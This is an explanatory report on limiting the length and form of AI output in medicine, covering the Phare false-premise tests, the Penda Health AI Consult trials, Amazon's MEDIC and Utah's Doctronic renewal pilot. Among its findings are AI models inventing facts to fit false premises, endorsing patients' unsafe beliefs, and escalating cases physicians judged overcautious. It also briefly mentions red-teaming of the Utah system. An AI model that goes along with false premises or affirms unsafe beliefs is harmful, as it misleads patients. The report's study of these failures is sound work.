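Developers can restrict how much a model writes as well as the format it writes in. A short answer contains fewer statements that could be wrong, and a busy reader is more likely to finish it and act on it. Experiments on how length affects error have had mixed results. Evidence about busy readers comes from a group of clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool reviews clinicians' work and marks it green, yellow or red.

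### Brevity and false premises

Phare is a benchmark from Giskard, a company that sells testing software for AI systems. One of its tests checks whether a model goes along with a question based on false news. The test used 876 such questions in English, French and Spanish, drawn from satirical material (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, *Phare*, 2025). One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. There was no such plan, but a model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

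The researchers gave 17 models either a neutral instruction to answer questions or one that also asked for brevity, for example "in a few words". They used several wordings of each. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to false premises in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o and three Claude models. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six with no significant change.

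The sample counts indicate that each question appeared in only one of the two styles, so if the brief group had harder questions, their difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of brevity. Any such imbalance was probably small, because six models showed no significant change.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a good rebuttal needs space because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give accurate information. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a model could have passed under the scoring rules by replying "That never happened", which is shorter than most invented answers. Asking for a few words may also make the model more likely to continue with a bare fact, such as the name of a country, than with a correction. Phare did not test either explanation.

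All 17 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Giskard's second round included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that the newest flagship models were no better on factuality than those from 18 months earlier, and that reasoning models had no advantage when a false premise was subtle. Giskard did not report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions in that round, so the effect of brevity on current models is still unclear.

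### Errors per statement and errors per answer

When the question is sound, longer answers tend to be less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. They split each biography into single factual statements and checked these against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support them. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For 140 topics other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

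They also tested three possible causes. Planting an error in the first sentence hardly affected the accuracy of the rest, so early mistakes caused few later ones. Placing a longer passage on another topic before the text made almost no difference either. But when the model wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, it was 2 to 3 points less accurate than when it split them between two parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and then states less reliable ones. If so, a length limit removes the statements most likely to be wrong.

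These figures describe errors per statement, but a patient may act on the answer as a whole. In a hypothetical example, a long answer about a painkiller makes 20 statements, two of them wrong, and a short answer makes four, one of them wrong. The short answer has half as many errors, but its error rate per statement is 25% rather than 10%. A developer could truthfully report that brevity halved the errors or that it made each statement less reliable. Neither figure would reflect the harm if the short answer left out a warning that people with stomach ulcers should not take the drug.

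*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a similar reversal in answers based on retrieved documents. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones on a measure of how well the documents supported the claims in each answer. After a statistical adjustment for length, they scored 0.110 lower. The adjusted figure suggests that brevity did not make the model more careful. It is less useful for predicting how many errors a reader will see, since a concise answer contains fewer claims.

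Brevity may also prevent some reasoning mistakes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 standard questions and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Asking for short replies, such as fewer than 50 words on a maths problem, raised the large models' accuracy on these questions by 26.3 points. The selection probably inflates this gain, because large models had done unusually badly on these questions and many other prompt changes might also have helped. Brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, and accuracy fell when the prompt allowed only a final answer.

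### What a short answer can leave out

An accurate answer can still be unsafe because of what it omits. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) uses a rubric that rates medical answers by the harm their omissions could cause. Answers that leave out emergency warning signs or life-threatening reasons not to take a treatment get the worst rating. A milder failure is an accurate answer that lacks safety-netting, the doctors' term for telling patients what to do if symptoms persist or get worse.

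Safety-netting often goes beyond the question asked, so it is easy to lose when a model shortens an answer. A parent who asks whether paracetamol is suitable for a child's fever can get a correct "yes", but the longer answer would also have told the parent to get help if the child became difficult to wake.

Answers can omit such advice even without a length limit. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) analysed 128 high-risk conversations from four countries in the Global South. In 50 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or answered beyond its competence. In 9, it gave potentially harmful advice with no warning. One reply recommended paraquat, a highly toxic herbicide, to an untrained user without mentioning its toxicity or protective equipment. The study did not test whether shorter replies made such omissions more common.

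An answer can include a warning and still be unsafe. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested models with simulated patients who pressed for unsafe advice over several turns. Nearly all the unsafe replies supported the patient's unsafe belief or treated it as reasonable, and many of them also mentioned risks or recommended professional care. A short, clear "no" would have been safer than such a long reply. A developer who shortens medical answers therefore has to specify what must stay in, starting with a clear recommendation and the signs that should send the patient to a doctor.

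### How AI Consult sorts its advice

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record for mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and the results of giving it to half of Penda's clinicians.

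An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in the study runs automatically when a clinician fills in an important field and moves on. These fields cover the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. The model returns a colour from a closed list, along with a reason and an action to consider, both in free text.

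Green means the model found no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

The model assigns the colours by following a prompt that defines each one and gives examples. The prompt also summarises clinical guidelines and describes conditions at Penda. Staff set the thresholds by rewriting the prompt. They added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, would produce a red alert. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for incomplete patient histories. Asking for fuller histories was reasonable, but the clinics would have had to change how they kept notes too much, so staff chose a more lenient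 threshold. The model has no option such as "not enough information", so it has to assign green, yellow or red even when the notes have gaps.

The three levels are meant to limit alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings begin to ignore them. Penda's first design had only red pop-ups, so it could not raise a lesser concern without interrupting the clinician. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. In an early version, closing a red pop-up started a new check of a half-written note, which could produce another red pop-up. Engineers found this loop in testing and changed the trigger.

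### The Penda study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. The study covered 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. Its abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen.

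A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period, which began on 1 March, the tool group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It also had 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So the doctors still judged the treatment wrong in some important way in about half of the tool group's visits. Agreement between doctors on what counted as an error was only fair, so some of these cases may be differences of opinion.

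The doctors judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. By the end of the study, their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Part of the measured improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care.

The study compared care with and without the tool, so it does not isolate the effect of the colour format. GPT-4o's advice, the automatic checks, the compulsory pop-ups and the coaching could all have contributed. Nobody knows whether the same advice would have worked as well in a plain paragraph. Testing that would require giving all clinicians the same advice and changing only how it appeared on screen.

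### Results before and after coaching

Clinicians received training at the start, but Penda did not actively encourage them to use the tool until March. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller in this first month than later, and neither was statistically significant.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% |
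| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the final check of at least one category was still red. This share was 35–40% in both groups at the start, so the alerts were changing few decisions. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked. The share fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

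Coaching may not explain the whole change. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some of the early red alerts had not been reliably visible. Since Penda did not randomly assign coaching, the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these repairs.

The share of visits in which the first check of any category gave a red result also fell in the tool group, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. The clinicians may also have learned what kind of notes avoid a red result.

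### Errors that remained under each colour

Korom and colleagues compared the doctors' ratings with the last colour the tool gave in each category.

| Type of error | Error rate under red | Error rate under yellow | Error rate under green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

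The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Doctors still found a treatment error in a third of visits where the treatment had a green tick. Those ticks were in a valid format but wrong, and they gave a busy clinician no reason to recheck the treatment.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the tool group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Even if staff had noticed and reported every case, finding no harm in 20,589 visits would still be compatible, by the rule of three, with harm in up to about one visit in 6,900.

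In three of the seven cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. In another, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had generated several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not reliably visible at the time.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

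### The 2026 trial

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool improved patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, with a fixed output schema and a cap of 1,024 tokens, more than enough for a colour and a few sentences. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

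The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

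In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The tool also seems to have mattered in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited it with helping her detect a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Penda added no incentives to follow the tool's advice during the trial. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the tool showed green when the clinician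 had made a mistake.

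## Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy, an online pharmacy in the United States, built a system that can decline to answer, unlike Penda's tool, which had to give every record a colour even when the notes had gaps. The system, MEDIC (short for "medication direction copilot"), drafts the line on a label that tells a patient how to take a drug. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares MEDIC with two systems that write more freely, then reports a test of it in the pharmacy.

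### From the prescriber's note to the label

Prescribers often write directions in shorthand, such as "PRN" for "as needed" or "QID" for "four times a day". A pharmacy technician retypes them in plain words, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds a mistake, the order goes back for correction. An error caught and corrected before it reaches the patient is called a near miss.

Some notes omit details the patient needs, so translating them is not enough. A patient given "500 mg before procedure" has to work out how many tablets make 500 mg and whether to swallow them. A clearer label would read "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". A full direction has a verb (take), a dose (one tablet), a route (by mouth) and a frequency (once daily), sometimes with extra information such as "for pain".

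A single wrong word in the dosing frequency can kill a patient. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take the drug methotrexate once a week, while some cancer patients take it daily. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) describes a patient whose prescription for 20 mg weekly went to the pharmacy as 20 mg daily. The pharmacy's software let the pharmacist bypass a high-dose alert, and the patient took 100 mg within a week and died. In another case, the prescription was correctly written for 15 mg once weekly, but the pharmacy labeled it once daily. Nobody noticed for three weeks, and the patient needed a long hospital stay.

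Such mistakes are uncommon but continue to occur. The Sentinel Initiative's *Methotrexate, Oral & Wrong Frequency Dosing Errors*, a study for the US drug regulator, reported an incidence of 0.4% in one Californian health system. The British regulator's bulletin *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* counted 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020.

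Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's designers, explains in Stanford's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that ordinary training hardly penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily". In "Take six tablets by mouth once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis", that change leaves nine of the ten words correct. Automatic measures of translation quality have the same weakness, because they score a text by its overlap with a reference version.

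### MEDIC's three stages

In a hypothetical example that follows MEDIC's steps, a prescriber orders methotrexate tablets with the note "6 tabs po once wkly for RA".

1. **Clean-up.** Software applies hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge to expand abbreviations and correct spelling. The note becomes "6 tablets by mouth once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis".
2. **Extraction.** A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the parts of the text. It marks "6 tablets" as the dose, "by mouth" as the route, "once weekly" as the frequency and "for rheumatoid arthritis" as the reason. It finds no verb.
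3. **Assembly.** Software looks up the drug in a catalogue, which lists the parts its directions need and the standard wording for some of them. It adds "take", puts the parts in a fixed order and produces "Take 6 tablets by mouth once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis".

The technician then sees this as a suggestion and can accept, edit or reject it.

The restriction is tighter than a schema because the model never writes the directions. It can only attach one of nine labels to words already in the text, so it cannot invent a second dose at bedtime, for example. It can still overlook or mislabel a word.

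Pais and colleagues trained the model to copy what the prescriber wrote, including any mistakes, and left corrections to the assembly stage. If the prescriber had written "daily" by mistake, the model would extract "daily" and MEDIC would suggest it, unless the catalogue held a different frequency for that drug. For methotrexate, ISMP recommends that order systems default to weekly dosing and accept a daily order only after someone enters and verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis.

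To train the extraction model, specialists labelled about 1,000 past directions, and software recombined the labelled parts into 10,000 artificial directions. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 parts, four of them frequencies. This test was easier than real use because the same method generated the training and test directions, while real prescriptions also contain phrases that the method does not produce.

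The rules around a model can also introduce errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested small models that read photographed prescriptions, with software that matched each drug to nearby numbers. Across three versions of the system, this matching step caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In one error, the software gave atorvastatin metformin's twice-daily schedule because its search for a number extended into the metformin line. MEDIC's fixed rules therefore don't guarantee a correct direction, and they need testing as much as its model does.

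### When MEDIC suggests nothing

After filling any gaps it can from the catalogue, MEDIC applies five stopping rules. It suggests nothing if any of these conditions holds:

1. An extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet that the patient should "take".
2. The model has extracted more than one value for the same part, such as one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime.
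3. There is a dose but no verb, and the drug's directions need one.
4. There is no frequency.
5. There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule.

The technician then types the direction without a suggestion. The software stops when it finds a contradiction or gap, however confident the model is, so MEDIC does not have to detect its own uncertainty, as a model choosing an escape option does.

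The five rules do not check whether a direction suits the patient. For example, a complete direction with the wrong frequency passes all of them if the catalogue lists no frequency for the drug.

The second rule mainly catches directions with more than one schedule. These make up less than 2% of Amazon Pharmacy's directions but are more prone to error. Pais and colleagues excluded these directions from the study, so its results do not apply to them.

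### The comparison on 1,200 prescriptions

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two models that generated whole directions as free text. They trained T5, a text-to-text model, on 1.5 million pairs of prescriber notes and pharmacist-approved directions. They prompted Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, with up to ten examples.

Reviewers read each system's suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them. The counts are estimates because no pharmacy had used these suggestions. Amazon kept the absolute numbers confidential and published only ratios to MEDIC's count.

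| Measure | T5 compared with MEDIC | Claude 2.1 compared with MEDIC |
|---|---|---|
| All near misses | 1.51 times as many (95% CI 1.03 to 2.31) | 4.38 times as many (95% CI 3.13 to 6.64) |
| Near misses with severe clinical potential | No significant difference | 5.87 times as many (95% CI 2.1 to 19.0) |

The Claude figures are for its best version, which had ten examples. In one error, it added a bedtime insulin dose that could have been lethal.

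Compared with MEDIC, T5 also did not make significantly more errors of dose or frequency, the kind that led to the methotrexate deaths. There were few such errors, so the study could have missed a real difference. The evidence that MEDIC was safer than T5 therefore rests on the total number of errors, which includes many less serious ones.

The prompts put Claude at a disadvantage. In the main comparison, Claude received the prescriber's note without MEDIC's catalogue entry for the drug, which could leave it unclear whether the drug was a tablet or an injection. The prompt also stated that no more information was available and instructed Claude to print only the suggested direction, with no option for reporting a missing dose. T5's 1.5 million training examples all ended in a finished direction, so it had no examples of declining either.

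Pais and colleagues added the catalogue information to the prompts for Claude, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro and tested the models on a small set of artificial examples. All three improved but still had difficulty with the hardest cases. The researchers did not repeat the count on 1,200 prescriptions with these prompts.

### Where the freer model makes its errors

MEDIC offered a suggestion for about 80% of the prescriptions. On those, T5 had 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC (95% CI 0.33 to 0.92). T5 did worse overall because of the prescriptions for which MEDIC made no suggestion.

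The published ratios are enough to estimate how T5's errors divide between the two groups. The estimate assumes that MEDIC made no near misses where it stopped, since it suggested nothing there. If MEDIC made 100 near misses in total, the others follow:

| System | Where MEDIC answers (about 80%) | Where MEDIC stops (about 20%) | All prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 (assumed) | 100 |
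| T5 | 58 | 93 | 151 |

The 93 is 151 minus 58. By this estimate, about one fifth of the prescriptions accounted for 62% of T5's near misses, and T5's error rate on them was about six times its rate on the rest.

These figures are rough because Amazon rounded the 80% to the nearest multiple of 20% to protect confidential data. MEDIC may therefore have stopped on 10% to 30% of prescriptions, and T5's error rate on those would be about 4 to 14 times its rate on the others.

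The confidence intervals add more uncertainty. Combining the ends of the two intervals that give the smallest difference (1.03 and 0.92) leaves only 11 near misses in the group where MEDIC stopped for every 100 of MEDIC's own. The opposite ends give 198. The real range is probably narrower, because both ratios use the same MEDIC count and are likely to rise and fall together. Still, the calculation is better evidence that T5's errors were concentrated in these cases than of how concentrated they were.

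Pais and colleagues found that T5 kept producing directions with misleadingly high confidence in these harder cases. Stopping T5 whenever its confidence was low would therefore not have fixed the problem. The catalogue and the check for missing parts, both outside the model, provided the useful signal.

A pharmacy could also run MEDIC's stopping rules first and have T5 write the direction whenever none of them applied, though the study did not test this combination. Based on the published ratios, it would leave 58 near misses for every 100 with MEDIC alone, with the same coverage. It might not reduce serious harm, since the two systems did not differ detectably on severe near misses.

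On this evidence, building directions from labelled parts did not make MEDIC more accurate than a well-trained model writing free text. MEDIC's advantage came from sometimes stopping without producing directions. Its restricted form also needed only 1,000 labelled examples, while T5 used 1.5 million past directions, which few pharmacies have. When T5 had only 100 examples, it scored lower for similarity to approved directions than MEDIC's clean-up rules alone.

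The same arithmetic gives a different result for Claude 2.1. On prescriptions where MEDIC answered, Claude made 4.36 times as many severe near misses as MEDIC (95% CI 1.44 to 14.0), compared with 5.87 times overall. Under the same assumption, about three quarters of Claude's severe near misses were on prescriptions MEDIC would have answered. The stopping rules, which help most when a model's errors cluster in cases they can recognise, would therefore not have prevented most of them.

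### The work left for technicians

Counting a stopped prescription as zero near misses makes MEDIC look safer than it is, because a technician still has to type the direction and may get it wrong. The table above does not include these errors.

If technicians accepted every suggestion from either system, T5 would produce 151 near misses. MEDIC would produce 100, plus any mistakes the technicians made on the prescriptions where it stopped. MEDIC's total would be lower only if they made fewer than 51 mistakes on those prescriptions, a little over half of T5's 93. The study did not measure how many they made. Technicians can look up the drug and query unclear orders, but prescriptions with contradictions or gaps are also the ones they are most likely to get wrong.

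MEDIC also gives technicians some help with these cases by checking what they type. It extracts the parts of the prescriber's note and of the typed direction, and flags any differences. This could have caught the methotrexate label that changed "weekly" to "daily", because the original note was right, but not the fatal order that already said "daily" when it arrived.

In a test, the function flagged 95.1% of 795 typing errors that pharmacists had already found. The test included only known errors, so it could not measure how often the function raises false alarms, which could cause alert fatigue if frequent. Pais and colleagues report that the function performed differently in live use, and they attribute this to unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data.

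### The result in production

Amazon then deployed MEDIC in its pharmacy, replacing an older system that combined rules with machine learning. The rate of near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% CI 26% to 40%). *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a summary on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives the reduction as 3%, which appears to be a misprint.

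MEDIC also offered suggestions 18.3% more often than the older system, so declining more cases can't explain the improvement in production. Technicians chose its suggestions 28.5% more often, and the share of chosen suggestions that they edited fell by 44.3%.

This was a before-and-after comparison, which Pais and colleagues acknowledge is a weak design. New staff or a different mix of prescriptions could have affected the near-miss rate. MEDIC itself was also changing, because specialists could review suggestions that technicians had rejected or heavily edited, then update the catalogue or the training data. The 33% figure therefore reflects the whole programme, including the suggestions, the flags and the continuing repairs, not just the stopping rules or the restricted form.

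Amazon has since claimed larger improvements. Amazon Science's *The life of a prescription at Amazon Pharmacy* reports that automation cut near misses by 50% and made processing up to 90% faster. An Amazon engineer repeats the speed figure in AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI*. Neither page gives a comparison period or a confidence interval, so the 33% figure is better supported.

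Amazon had a commercial interest in the result, and some of the researchers were its employees. The study is also hard to check because its absolute numbers are confidential. A 33% fall could mean three fewer near misses per 10,000 prescriptions or 300 fewer, and the benefit to patients depends on which it was.

### Near misses as a measure of safety

Near misses are easy to count because each one sends an order back for correction. They are also more frequent than errors that reach patients and tend to have similar causes. Bayati describes them as a proxy for errors. Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients, so they could not determine whether fewer people took a wrong dose.

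The number of near misses depends on how many mistakes there are and what share of them pharmacists catch. In a hypothetical pharmacy, technicians make 1,000 mistakes and pharmacists catch 90%, so there are 900 near misses and 100 mistakes reach patients. Then a new system produces tidier directions with just as many mistakes, and pharmacists who have come to trust them catch only 60%. Near misses fall by a third, to 600, while mistakes that reach patients rise from 100 to 400.

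There is no evidence that this happened at Amazon Pharmacy, but the production figures alone can't rule it out. Technicians may have edited less because the suggestions were better or because they were checking less carefully. The review of 1,200 prescriptions doesn't resolve this, because it did not include the older production system. A stronger test would have independent pharmacists recheck a random sample of approved labels from before and after the change, without knowing which system had produced them.

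Pharmacists continued to check every order, so the study tested MEDIC as an aid to people and does not support letting such a system write labels unchecked. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024), in *Using AI to improve medication safety*, argue that reducing medication errors for patients will take more than turning prescriptions into plain English. A clear label with the correct frequency does not help a patient whose doctor chose the wrong drug.

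### Later models and related tests

Claude 2.1, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro were all available by the end of 2023, and T5 is older. Much stronger models have replaced them, so the ratio of 4.38 is not an estimate for current general-purpose models. Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on MEDIC's exact task.

Amazon kept the staged design at least until 2025. According to a company post reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Going beyond AI assistants*, small specialised models identified the dose and frequency, and a separate step with safety rules assembled the direction. The company reports that splitting the task worked better than using one model for all of it, but gives no figures. Speed may also have favoured small models. In the original study, MEDIC took about 0.2 seconds per direction, compared with about 8 seconds for Claude.

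Research on related tasks suggests that doses remain harder to extract than drug names. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested several models on patients' accounts of their medication using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false extractions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.952 on drug names but 0.751 on doses, the highest dose score of any model tested. Patients describe doses far less consistently than prescribers do, so these scores probably understate how well the models would read prescriptions.

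In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated instructions that models wrote for prescriptions. ChatGPT-4 had a median score of 88.4. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5 by itself and 79.9 with access to patient leaflets, though the difference between the two Llama versions was not statistically significant. The scores combine errors with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a clear instruction could score well despite a dangerous mistake.

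A new test of MEDIC's task would need to give current models the drug catalogue, allow them to decline, and include prescriptions that no system should complete. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* offers an example of including such cases. It kept directions from which nobody could work out a daily dose, so a method had to recognise that the information was missing to get them right.

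## Prescription renewals from a fixed drug list in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, can renew some prescriptions without anyone checking first. The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190. At Amazon Pharmacy, by contrast, a pharmacist checks every order before it goes out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The office can set aside state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system went live in December 2025, a few weeks before the state announced it. The aim is to reduce the delays that leave people with chronic conditions without their medication, according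 to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### What the AI may do

The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The original drug list had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out injectables and controlled drugs, which are legally restricted because of the risk of abuse. The state has since removed two entries, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One was flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and the other contained butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets.

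The agreement therefore restricts both the drug and the action, with an escape option of escalating the case to a physician. If a patient needs a lower dose, a different drug or no drug at all, the AI cannot arrange this, so escalation is the only correct output.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical example that follows the agreement, a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left.

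1. **Identity.** She creates an account, and an outside service verifies who she is.
2. **Prescription.** She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If this fails, the system tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support.
3. **Dispensing record.** Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over the case.
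4. **Interview.** The AI asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. **Decision.** The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates.
6. **Pharmacy.** The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

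The patient can ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, she must see a clinician in person or by video.

The second and third steps resemble MEDIC's stopping rules because they compare the request with outside evidence. The interview and the decision depend on the patient's answers and the AI's judgement. The agreement requires escalation when information conflicts or a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but it does not state the thresholds.

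### Three phases of physician review

In phase one, which the agreement set at 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, so most mistaken renewals would never be routinely reviewed.

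The state later tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, the first 250 prescriptions could have been mostly for blood pressure tablets, with hardly any for blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, phase one will need at least 2,250 prescriptions.

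Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of renewals in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every renewal in that phase. That is a large difference for a blood thinner. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, seven months after the launch.

### What the list controls

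The list controls which drugs the AI can renew. If ordinary software enforces the list, renewing an opioid is an out-of-set error, which the software can block even when someone deceives the model. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside team had attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office added that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation.

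The list also excludes methotrexate, so the AI can't renew a prescription that mistakes the drug's weekly dose for a daily one, an error that has killed patients. But the list doesn't give maximum doses. The dose comes from the earlier prescription, so if that dose was wrong, the AI may renew it.

Restricting renewals to a fixed list of drugs does not ensure that a patient should still take the drug being renewed. Suppose a man with diabetes asks to renew metformin, which is on the list. His kidneys have deteriorated since his last blood test, but he doesn't know it. His identity, pill bottle and dispensing record all match, and he answers every question honestly. The AI renews the drug for 90 days at the same dose. The renewal is valid, but a physician with a recent kidney test might have reduced the dose or stopped the drug.

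Using a fixed drug list also does not ensure that the patient's account is true. A patient may forget to mention a supplement, or hide a side effect to avoid a delay. The photograph shows that a bottle exists, and the dispensing record shows that a pharmacy filled the prescription, but neither shows that the patient takes the tablets as directed.

### The state's figures

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

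For every 100 requests, these percentages give:

| AI's output | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 9 |

The six renewals in the second row matter most for safety. In phase one, a physician stops them before they reach the pharmacy, but in the later phases the AI would send them there itself.

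Some reports give an agreement rate of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of those cases.

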